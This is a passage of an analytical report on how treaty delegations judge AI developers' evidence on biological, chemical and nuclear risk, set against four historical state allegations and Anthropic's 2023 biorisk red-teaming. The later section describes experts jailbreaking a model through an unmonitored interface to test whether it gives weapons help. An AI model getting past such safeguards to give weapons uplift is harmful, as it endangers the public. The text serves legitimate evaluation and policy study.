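# How weapons-treaty delegations judge AI developers' evidence on biological, chemical and nuclear risk

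## What counts as evidence in weapons treaties, and what AI developers publish

Three treaties contain most of the international law on weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical ones. Each treaty's members, called States Parties, send delegations of diplomats and advisers to regular meetings, where they review compliance and consider whether new science has changed the danger.

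In recent years those delegations have faced a new kind of claim. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test how much their models might help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and they publish part of what they find. Some of the findings are alarming, but they come from firms that sell the models, and outsiders often cannot see the full tests. Delegations seldom explain their reasoning in public, so it is hard to observe how much weight they give these findings. Writers on the subject infer it from what delegations cite, whom they invite to speak, how they vote and what they say in their statements.

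Treaty bodies have, however, spent decades handling claims that were secret, partisan or both, and their habits are the natural place to begin.

### How the three treaties take in facts

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on site. In *Information collection and evaluation*, the IAEA lists three sources of information: the state itself, which supplies the great majority; the agency's own verification work; and other sources, such as scientific papers, commercial satellite images and material volunteered by other governments. The volunteered material is a very small part of the total, and the agency validates it and compares it with its other information. The agency's conclusions depend on its access. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear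 material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. For 61 of the others, it could conclude this only about the material those states had declared.

Intelligence volunteered by governments causes more disputes than its small volume would suggest. The IAEA began to rely on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when it learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) explains that a government may degrade photographs of a suspected site before handing them over, which makes them harder for the agency to authenticate. Russian diplomats called the new approach "intelligence-driven", and Iran's ambassador called it a Western pretext for entering the national security domain of developing countries. The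 complaint has persisted. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf argued that reliance on intelligence from certain states had politicised the agency's work. The director general ultimately has to judge whether such material is genuine. Mohamed ElBaradei rejected intelligence on Iraq in 2003, while his successor, Yukiya Amano, later accepted intelligence on Iran.

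The CWC has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its long dispute with Syria is a fair example of how it works. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, and OPCW staff soon found gaps in the declaration. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, reports 26 such issues, of which 7 had been settled in twelve years. By then the Assad government had fallen and inspectors could travel. In a year they visited 20 sites, took 19 samples and received more than 50,000 pages of records. In May they found undeclared chemical munitions, as UN Geneva (2026) reported. Inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration since 2014, but they could not prove it incomplete until a new government gave them access.

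The OPCW's standard of proof for deciding who carried out an attack is "reasonable grounds" to believe. In January 2026 its investigators applied that standard to a 2016 attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita and concluded that a helicopter under Syrian air force control had dropped at least one gas cylinder there. In other cases the organisation can do little more than circulate documents. In February 2026 five European governments informed it that their own investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin. The Director-General circulated their letter and Russia's replies to every State Party. He said that any such poisoning would fall under the convention, but did not rule on the chemical findings. On allegations from the war in Sudan, he told states that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative and had received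 no sufficiently substantiated request.

The BWC has no inspectorate and no standing scientific body. Its members file annual returns on relevant laboratories and activities, known as confidence-building measures. In CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, counted 113 returns for 2024; the treaty now has 189 members. He added that there is broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to judge compliance. They are not legally binding, and according to *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* the treaty has no formal capacity to compile or summarise them.

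The BWC relies largely on what states choose to tell one another. A national statement is a position that a state reads out or files in its own name. A working paper is a document that a state or group of states submits to a meeting, and it does not need peer review or anyone else's agreement. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists 44 working papers for the December meeting, five of them from Russia alone or with allies. The CWC can also draw on its Scientific Advisory Board, 25 experts whom states nominate and the Director-General appoints. Under the OPCW terms of reference, they serve in their individual capacity. One of the board's temporary groups has studied AI.

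None of these channels was designed for companies, so a developer's test results reach a treaty meeting when a state cites them, an adviser summarises them or a non-governmental organisation raises them. By then, the results have usually lost some detail.

### Why one doubting state can block a conclusion

After a treaty meeting hears a claim, its delegations must still agree to endorse it. The NPT's review conferences and the BWC's meetings decide this by consensus, without a vote. A text passes only if no delegation objects, so one delegation can block it even if all the others support it.

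The 2026 NPT review conference ended without consensus after diplomats from 130 states had worked for four weeks on an eight-page text. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, Iran refused it, and on 22 May the conference president announced that he would not put the text forward. Strictly speaking, no state blocked the text, because the president had already seen that there was no consensus. At the 2022 conference Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and at the 2015 conference the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, counts each of the three as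 a deadlock over a single regional issue.

The need for consensus, rather than faulty evidence, explains these failures. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which can decide by vote, had already found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Many states wanted the conference to express concern at that finding, but it could not because every state, including Iran, had to agree.

The BWC's Working Group, which has spent four years on proposals to strengthen the treaty, faces the same rule at its last session, due to open on 7 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegations had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report by late August, but states are released from every agreed paragraph if the whole report does not pass. That month, the United States alone declined to join the other delegations in agreeing wording on geographical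 and gender balance among scientific experts.

When a conference under the Chemical Weapons Convention is deadlocked, Article VIII requires the chair to defer the vote for 24 hours and seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In June 2018 states used this rule, by 82 votes to 24, to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Kafr Zeita finding depends on that decision.

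Under consensus, a majority that accepts a finding cannot put it on the record over another state's objection. A state with its own reasons for objecting needs only a plausible doubt, and a secret method or a source with a stake in the result easily provides one. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about a claim's quality from a treaty meeting's failure to endorse it. Scientific reports may avoid this problem. In February 2026, many of the BWC delegations that wanted consensus reports from a future scientific body accepted that such a report could set out the experts' differing views side by side, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

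### What developers publish

Developers put most of their public safety evidence in system cards, which are reports released with a new model that give selected safety test results. The tests differ considerably in what they can establish.

In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from a model in order to find its weaknesses. This is a good way to discover that a model will give a dangerous answer, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teamers rarely ask whether anyone could act on the answer, or whether a determined person could have found it with a web search. Many campaigns also take place in private, and developers publish only a brief summary in the system card.

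Question-and-answer benchmarks are cheaper and easier to repeat. The developer gives the model a fixed set of questions, on laboratory methods for instance, and compares its score with that of human experts. A high score shows that the model has knowledge, but not that a person could use the model to complete a task. A low score can understate what the model knows, because a refusal to answer looks the same as not knowing. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark, from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it also meant that readers could not directly compare the result with older ones.

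An uplift study comes closest to answering the question delegations care about. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other resources, such as internet search. The study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

A harmless example: suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners to repair bicycles. She recruits 60 people who have never adjusted a gear and divides them by lot. Thirty get tools, an hour and an internet connection; the other thirty get the same and the chatbot. A mechanic who does not know who had the chatbot then tests every bicycle. Say that 9 people succeed with search alone and 18 with the chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express uplift as a ratio:

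U = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

In the example, U is 60 per cent divided by 30 per cent, or 2. Some of that could be luck. With 30 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.7. With 10 in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 0.7 to 5.9, and the researcher could not rule out that the chatbot made no difference. The success rate with search alone also limits how high U can go. If nobody succeeds with search alone, one success with the chatbot makes U infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning flag for a wholly new capability. If 30 per cent succeed with search alone, U cannot rise above 3.3 however good the chatbot is. A reader therefore needs the two success rates as well as the ratio.

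Measuring how much a model helps people is harder for weapons, because no ethical researcher can have volunteers build one. Studies instead use proxy tasks, such as writing a plan or carrying out a safe laboratory procedure, and the results do not always predict performance on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output. They reviewed the uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found samples that were too small, missing control groups, and methods too different to compare.

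Developers then use the test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The thresholds are qualitative. OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. Each company decides how much help is significant. An announcement that a model has reached a threshold, or that the company can no longer rule it out, therefore reflects the company's judgement of the evidence, and two careful firms with identical data could decide differently.

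McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found that system cards frequently omit basic details of method, which often makes such a decision hard for an outsider to follow. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, they drew up a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its checklist includes a sample question, the exact version of the model tested, whether its safeguards were switched on, how human experts scored, and what result would have proved the conclusion wrong. The standard covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test would still pass if it were fully described.

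Developers have good reason to omit some details. Publishing a dangerous question with the model's best answer may create an information hazard, the risk that a published finding helps someone do the harm it describes. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in the card.

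### Five questions for any source

Five plain questions are more useful for judging a source than the label "scientific" or "official", which settles little. The questions apply equally to a professor, a spy agency and a company.

| Question | Journal article | Intelligence claim | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see the method and data? | Mostly, apart from hazardous details | Hardly ever | In part |
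| Can they repeat the test? | In principle, though few do | No | Seldom, if the model version or the questions are private |
| What does the source gain if believed? | Career credit, grants | Support for its policy | Sales, reputation, a say in the rules |
| Has anyone independent checked it? | Referees read it but do not rerun it | Only if inspectors get in | Sometimes, often at the developer's invitation |
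| What does the source lose if it is wrong? | Standing, perhaps a retraction | Credibility at the next allegation | Some reputation |

The journal article does best, but readers tend to forget that referees judge the manuscript and hardly ever repeat the work. Merck published on its painkiller Vioxx in leading medical journals, yet it obscured worrying data about the drug for five years, as McCaslin and colleagues recount.

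An intelligence claim fails on visibility and repetition almost by definition. It can still hold up on the fourth question, because a treaty body with inspectors can sometimes check the claim on site, as the OPCW eventually did in Syria. No treaty gives anyone a right to inspect an AI company. The nearest equivalent is an independent evaluation, a test designed, run and reported by people the developer doesn't control. Testing falls some way short of that when the developer hires the outside testers and edits their results for its own card.

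A system card differs from a state's allegation on the third and fifth questions. A state that makes an allegation has a clear interest in one answer, whereas a developer has interests on both sides. A finding of low risk clears a product for sale, but a finding of high risk advertises how capable the product is and may support rules that suit the firm. A company that plays down a danger could also be ruined if a disaster follows, while one that exaggerates a danger will probably face no penalty. This gives readers some reason to take a reassuring card more seriously than the firm's commercial interest alone would suggest, and to ask for more evidence from an alarming one. The reason is weak, though, because disasters are rare and sales are immediate.

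### Unpublished, unverifiable and commercially interested

Critics of developers' claims often run three complaints together, and the remedies differ.

Treaty bodies routinely rely on evidence the public cannot read. The CWC obliges the OPCW to protect confidential information about the plants it inspects, and states accept its findings because they trust the inspectors who have seen that information. When the public cannot check an AI developer's evidence, the developer can solve the problem by publishing it, or solve most of the problem by showing it to a competent outsider who will vouch for it.

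Evidence is unverifiable when outsiders could not check it even if they had the full report. McCaslin and colleagues note that a very detailed system card may still not allow others to replicate its results, because these may depend on private versions of the model or on private tests. Evidence can be unverifiable whatever the motives of the people who produced it. If a university team tests a model that its developer later withdraws, no one can repeat the experiment, even though the team's paper is public and disinterested. Only access to the model would let others check the results.

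Evidence is commercially interested when its source makes money if others believe it, which is a reason to check it more carefully but doesn't prove it wrong. Volkswagen had a financial motive to manipulate its diesel emissions tests and did so, but outside researchers could measure the exhaust from its cars on the road. Commercial interest has done the most damage where checking was difficult, as with the tobacco industry, which funded sympathetic scientists and flawed research for decades. Disclosing conflicts of interest helps a little. In August 2026, BWC delegates discussed what should happen to a scientific adviser who failed to declare one, but could not agree whether the state that nominated the adviser would share the blame.

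A single system card may have all three defects, but an information hazard justifies only the first. It is a good reason to leave a laboratory protocol out of a public document, but not to deny qualified outsiders access to the model.

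## Four state allegations: yellow rain, Iraq, Salisbury and the laboratories in Ukraine

Governments often bring treaty bodies evidence that is as hard for outsiders to check as a system card. A state that accuses another of using or developing banned weapons usually keeps some of its material secret, relies on witnesses or tests that outsiders cannot reach, and gains if others believe it. The United States made two such accusations, over South-East Asia in 1981 and Iraq in 2003. Britain made one in 2018 after a poisoning in Salisbury, and Russia made one in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine. Salisbury was the only case in which international experts reached the scene within weeks, collected their own samples and had laboratories outside Britain test them.

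### Yellow rain

In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused Soviet-backed forces of attacking villages and resistance fighters in Laos and Cambodia with toxins, which the BWC bans. Most of the accounts from Laos came from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists before 1975. Refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow material that fell like rain. Haig's report to Congress in March 1982 and his successor George Shultz's report that November together listed about 400 attacks.

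The United States had testimony from refugees and soldiers, samples of the yellow material, and laboratory reports that the samples and alleged victims' blood and urine contained trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi make naturally. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (2008), by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Julian Perry Robinson, a British scholar of chemical weapons, examines all of this evidence. Both had been leading critics of the charge in the 1980s, so they are hardly neutral, but they work largely from telegrams and laboratory results that the US government released from 1986 onward.

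American officials made part of their case public, and Shultz wrote in the State Department's published update that the United States had invited others to examine the evidence with it. Yet the Congressional Research Service (1983), which briefs members of Congress, described the public evidence as mostly eyewitness and second-hand accounts, with toxicological tests and two contaminated Soviet gas masks from Afghanistan added later. The intelligence agencies said they were confident in their key judgements in a secret estimate, since declassified as *Use of Toxins and Other Lethal Chemicals in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*.

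The UN General Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to investigate, and his experts finished their work in late 1982. The State Department's *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) is a cable from the US mission in New York giving their conclusions. The experts travelled to Thailand and Pakistan but could not enter the territories where the attacks had supposedly taken place. Most of the people they met described events too far in the past for a medical examination to show anything. Two Hmong refugees said the yellow powder had touched them only two weeks earlier. Doctors found that both had a fungal skin infection at least three months old, and their blood contained no detectable trichothecenes.

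The group called its own chemical results inconclusive. It judged the laboratory methods described in governments' submissions adequate to identify the toxins correctly, but it could not tell whether the toxins came from an attack or natural exposure. In its final sentence, the group wrote that it could not call the allegations proven, but that it "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence" that someone had used a toxic substance in some instances.

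By then the samples had already cast doubt on the charge. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence establishment, had examined one under a microscope and found it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials concluded that the attackers had added the pollen on purpose. Kenneth Adelman, a US ambassador, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that there was good evidence that commercially produced pollen was used to carry the toxins.

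Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, then showed that the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, a pattern that a Soviet factory was unlikely to have produced. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots in April 1983 and concluded that they were bee droppings. The following March, he, Meselson and a Thai bee expert were near Chiang Mai when a swarm flying almost too high to see covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots in a few minutes. A US government team went to check in April, and bee droppings fell on its doctor and interpreter. Chinese scientists had published the same explanation in 1977, after villagers in Jiangsu province mistook bee droppings for poison from aircraft.

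The bees explained the yellow spots but not the toxins. Nearly all the positive results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had handled much larger quantities of trichothecenes for years, so traces left on equipment could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. Porton tested about 70 samples of all kinds and the Swedish defence laboratory about 50, and neither found any. The Army and Porton also each tested a portion of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest level, and found nothing. In 1987 an Army medical intelligence analyst found that 24 of 146 unexposed controls had tested positive, and concluded that the blood and urine tests could not serve as evidence. Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decomposed between tests, but Meselson and Robinson found no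 experiment to support this.

The UN experts had approved the methods after reading a description of them. The fault appeared only when other laboratories ran the same samples.

The refugees' testimony also weakened. From 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed them again and checked their stories against those of their neighbours. One man who had earlier described a gas attack that he saw "with his own eyes" now explained that others had told him about it. After two years, the team reported to Washington that the information about the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it only through freedom of information requests. Washington repeated the charge in its 1987 compliance report (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*) and has never withdrawn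 it.

Allied governments were slow to contradict Washington in public. Porton finished its tests in September 1984, and the public source Meselson and Robinson cite for the results is a written answer to the House of Commons from May 1986. Loyalty is a likely reason for the delay, though the British government gave none. Pugwash (1982), an international network of scientists concerned with weapons, blamed Washington's charge for much of the lack of progress in the chemical weapons talks, and most participants at its Geneva workshop that March thought the published evidence far too thin.

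Laboratory work has settled the dispute over the yellow samples as far as it can, but what happened to the Hmong is still disputed. Mai Der Vang, a writer and the daughter of Hmong refugees, told the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, that she had long been troubled by how readily people dismissed the Hmong accounts in favour of the bee theory. Bee droppings do not explain why people fell ill or died. Meselson and Robinson attribute the illnesses and deaths to disease, blast, smoke and possibly riot-control agents, which is plausible, but no investigator examined the villages at the time.

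### Powell's presentation on Iraq

On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the Security Council about Iraq, whose weapons programmes UN inspectors were then investigating. He told the members that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons, mounted on trucks and rail cars to evade inspectors. According to the UN summary of the meeting, he said that the United States had first-hand descriptions of the factories, and that within months they could produce as much biological poison as Iraq admitted having made in all the years before the 1991 Gulf War.

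This case was unusually public by the standards of intelligence. The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003) reproduces the whole speech with its slides. However, delegations saw the mobile factories only in artists' drawings. Powell also presented the defectors' stories alongside the inspectors' finding that Iraq had never fully accounted for its old biological stocks, which was true and which the Council already knew. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington research institute, thought the stories could well be true but might also be exaggerations by defectors eager to prove their worth.

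Powell cited four human sources for the mobile factories. According to the National Security Archive, the two main official American investigations, by a presidential commission and the Senate's intelligence committee, found that the CIA had relied mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, and had his information only indirectly. German intelligence was handling him. The German officer who supervised his case later told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was aghast at the speech, because his service had always told the Americans that the account "was not proven". *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, from the campaign site Leading to War, reprints the interview.

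The members of the Council knew none of this, but several were still unconvinced. The US government-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the foreign ministers of China, Russia and France asked for the inspectors to have more time. France was an American ally, so alliances don't fully predict who will believe an accusation. The Iraqi government replied that under Resolution 1441, which governed the inspections, Powell should have given his information to the inspectors. Iraq had an obvious interest in saying so, but only the inspectors could have tested his claims on the ground.

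In the nuclear part of the case, testing exposed forged evidence. Documents appeared to prove that Iraq had recently tried to buy uranium from Niger. On 7 March the IAEA told the Council that it had examined them with outside experts and that they were not authentic, and a week later Powell acknowledged that they might be false, according to a chronology by the Australian Parliament. Anyone with a copy of a forged document may be able to detect the forgery, but nobody outside the intelligence services could question Curveball.

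The Council did not act on Powell's presentation, and in March the United States invaded without a resolution authorising it. *Stories from the UN Archive* (2024), a UN history republished by Global Issues, says that UN inspectors reported after the invasion that they had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, and that Powell later regretted his remarks. In April 2004 he conceded that the information on the mobile laboratories had not been "solid", according to RFE/RL's *Powell Says U.S. Intelligence On Iraq Mobile Labs Flawed* (2004).

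The doubting delegations were therefore right. They had no better information, but inspectors were working on the ground, and the delegations could reasonably prefer the inspectors' findings to a story they could not check. Without inspectors, a delegation has to decide whether to trust the accuser.

### The nerve agent in Salisbury

A physical sample does not help much if only the accuser tests it. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and samples of nearby soil seemed to connect the plant with weapons production. James Lewis, a US technology policy analyst, recalls the strike in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) and regards it as a mistake.

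On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury, along with his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nicholas Bailey. British scientists identified the agent as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain then used a provision of the CWC to ask the OPCW for technical assistance.

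The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) describes its team's work between 19 and 23 March. The team took blood from the three patients after checking their identities against official photo documents, and took its own environmental samples from places where traces of the chemical were likely to remain. It kept both under a full chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each sample and when. It also asked for portions of the samples the British authorities had collected, so that it could check the British analysis on identical material. The team sent all the samples through the OPCW's own laboratory to several designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that have passed the organisation's regular tests of competence.

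The designated laboratories confirmed that Britain had identified the chemical correctly, and found that it was very pure. Later that year two more people, Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess, fell ill in nearby Amesbury. The OPCW (2018) repeated the procedure there and found the same chemical.

The public summary does not identify the chemical, where it was made or who used it. The chemical's name appears only in a classified report that any State Party may read. Britain had asked for help with identification, and chemical analysis alone could not have shown who was responsible. High purity may suggest a well-equipped laboratory, but many states have those.

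More than twenty governments, including most of Britain's allies, expelled Russian diplomats in late March, over two weeks before the OPCW published its analysis on 12 April. They relied on British intelligence and their relations with Britain. The OPCW's confirmation mattered more to states without close ties to Britain, and to anyone who suspected that the British scientists had made a mistake.

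IDSA's *CBW News* (2018), a digest from an Indian defence institute, reported that Russia attacked the investigation's technical methods and complained of lax control of samples at the OPCW. These objections were harder to sustain than a complaint about one national laboratory would have been, because Russia could read the full report and had to argue that several laboratories had made the same error with samples the OPCW itself had collected.

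Ahmet Üzümcü, then director-general of the OPCW, told the *Guardian* that the world could not go on without a way to identify perpetrators. In June 2018, a vote gave the OPCW this power for Syria. According to the State Department (2019), the same decision also directed further steps to strengthen the organisation in light of Salisbury. It did not give the OPCW the power to decide who was responsible in the Salisbury case.

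The method is now being extended to toxins. Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ створить мережу лабораторій для виявлення біотоксинів* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian state news agency, says that the CWC's members decided in November 2026 to let the OPCW designate laboratories to analyse biotoxins. No such network existed in 1981, when the case for yellow rain depended on a single contractor. The finding that Alexei Navalny died of a toxin still depends on laboratories belonging to the governments that made the finding.

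### The laboratories in Ukraine

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) cites a 2005 agreement under which the US Department of Defense has paid for work in Ukrainian laboratories. Neither side disputes this funding, but Washington and Kyiv describe the work as disease surveillance and laboratory safety, while Moscow alleges that it is military biology. The equipment, pathogens and trained staff would look much the same in either case, so proof that the programme existed did not establish its purpose.

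Russia had made this charge at a low level for a decade, according to Zanders (2023) in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. After invading Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it escalated the charge and offered documents that its forces had supposedly recovered from captured laboratories. It took these claims to the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. Other states repeatedly refuted them, and on 29 June Russia formally requested a meeting under the BWC, according to Quinn (2022) in *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*.

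Article V of the BWC commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. A formal consultative meeting is the strongest form of this, and states had held only one before, in 1997. According to Think Global Health, a policy site, the 1997 meeting also ended without consensus, and only its procedural report ever became public. The BWC has no inspectorate, so states at such a meeting can only hear both sides and ask questions.

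Delegations met in Geneva on 26 August and from 5 to 9 September 2022. Russia submitted a paper of questions to the United States about its obligations. A briefing prepared for the meeting, *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), had the heading "Missing evidence and a reversed logic". The second half of that heading is fair, because the questions shifted the burden of proof, and any answer that Russia called unsatisfactory could become a reason for suspicion. The United States and Ukraine replied with technical presentations before delegations from 89 countries, according to the US spokesman Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*. Price, who spoke for a party to the dispute, thought that they had dispelled the allegations. Liddle (2022) also rejected the charge in the British national statement, *Biological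 and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*.

No other state formally joined Russia's accusation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counted eight states that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that backed the United States and Ukraine. Because the meeting decided by consensus and Russia had a say in its conclusions, the official report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) records that delegations reached no consensus on the outcome and does not show how uneven the support was.

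Russia then used Article VI, which lets a state lodge a complaint with the Security Council and ask it to investigate. Lentzos notes in *Biological weapon allegations* that no state had done this before. On 2 November the Council voted on a Russian draft resolution to set up an investigating commission. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the draft failed. Lentzos concludes that members did not find the evidence convincing. The ten abstentions are consistent with that, but also with ten governments preferring not to take sides in a war.

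Neither procedure could have settled the matter. Under Article V the accused state has to agree to any finding against it, and under Article VI it may have a veto, as the United States did. Russia would have the same protection if another state accused it. Nobody could test the captured documents as the OPCW had tested the Salisbury samples, because an invading army had handled them and no neutral party had seen them collected. That autumn Russia asked the BWC's review conference for wording on the need for further investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*.

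In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, announced evidence of American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, and accused earlier officials of covering it up. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), the press release from her office, alleges dangerous research and poor oversight but does not allege that Ukraine or the United States made weapons.

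Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from a university biodefence programme in Virginia, examined the four declassified slides, which included a draft memo with unresolved comments in the margins. None came from a finished intelligence assessment, and two appeared to come from a Russian briefing. The newsletter also considered Gabbard's record as a source. She had denied that Syria's air force dropped a sarin bomb on Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, and weeks before the release Syria's new government had reported finding more than 50 bombs of the type used there. Ukraine's foreign ministry answered that Ukraine had never developed biological weapons and that states had already reviewed the accusations in 2022. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine denies biolab claims as Habbard map mislocates Kyiv* (2026) added that the map in the release put Kyiv in the wrong place and included a city that does not exist.

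Within a week, the head of Russia's radiological, chemical and biological defence troops, Alexei Rtishchev, called the American documents proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC, as Lenta.ru's *Россия заявила о доказательствах нарушения Украиной конвенции о биооружии* (2026) reported. In October the Russian diplomat Vorontsov cited Gabbard's announcement in the First Committee as support for Russia's case and said that Russia's reasonable questions still had no clear answer, according to *俄外交部：在五角大樓的支持下 在烏克蘭本地研發過生物武器組件* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If Pandora Report is right about the slides, the American release contained Russian material, which Russia then presented at the UN as an American admission. In that case, a delegation that took the release as independent support for Russia's claims would be counting the same source twice.

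### Secrecy on both sides

Intelligence and national statements are often no more open than a company's report, and some are less open. Readers of a system card can usually see which tests the developer ran and how the model scored, but in 2003 the Security Council could not see that Powell's four sources were in effect one man. In the yellow rain case, the Minnesota laboratory published its positive findings in a scientific journal but reported its control tests too poorly for readers to judge them, and the government did not disclose its own field team's doubts. A foreign ministry has no general advantage over a developer on the five questions about sources.

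Whether a claim held up depended partly on who controlled the samples and tests, not on secrecy alone. The OPCW still withholds the name of the Salisbury chemical from the public, yet its finding is the strongest of the four cases because people outside British control collected the samples and ran the tests. In the yellow rain case, refugees and soldiers had given samples to officials of several countries, including neutral Sweden, so laboratories outside the United States could find that the US accusation was wrong.

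Companies' accounts of users who sought help with biological weapons are more like Curveball's story than the Salisbury samples, because normally only the company has the conversations. A model is more like a sample, because its developer can give the same version to several laboratories at once, as Britain did with its share of the evidence. The developer doesn't have to make the model public to do this.

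## Anthropic's unpublished red-teaming and the Security Council meeting of July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on artificial intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, was one of the two outside experts who briefed the Council. For most of that year Anthropic had been testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but Clark did not mention the tests. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined them to a US Senate subcommittee, and the next day the company published a short account of them.

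### What Anthropic did and what it published

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The company and the experts worked out which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it to cause harm, and how accurate the answers would need to be. The experts then learned to question the model and to jailbreak it, or get past its safeguards. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that covers public users. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's abilities.

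The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were infrequent in most of the areas Anthropic studied, but not all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with internet access alone, and do some things they otherwise could not. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fast, and expected a real danger within two to three years. It also found that changing the training and filtering the model's answers reduced harmful output.

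Anthropic withheld the details as "highly sensitive". The post contains no scores or sample questions, and it does not identify the experts, the areas of biology or the version of the model. The work also could not fully support the post's claim about uplift compared with the internet. Anthropic still wanted to measure how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, so the claim seems to have rested on the judgement of the experts and the company rather than on a controlled trial.

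### What Clark told the Council

Britain held the Council's presidency that month and chose the briefers, Clark and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The British ambassador, Woodward (2023), circulated a concept note with her *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The note listed the design of weapons of mass destruction among the risks of advanced AI. She attributed the warnings to "many leading experts" without naming them, but named Bloomberg as the source of a forecast for the AI market.

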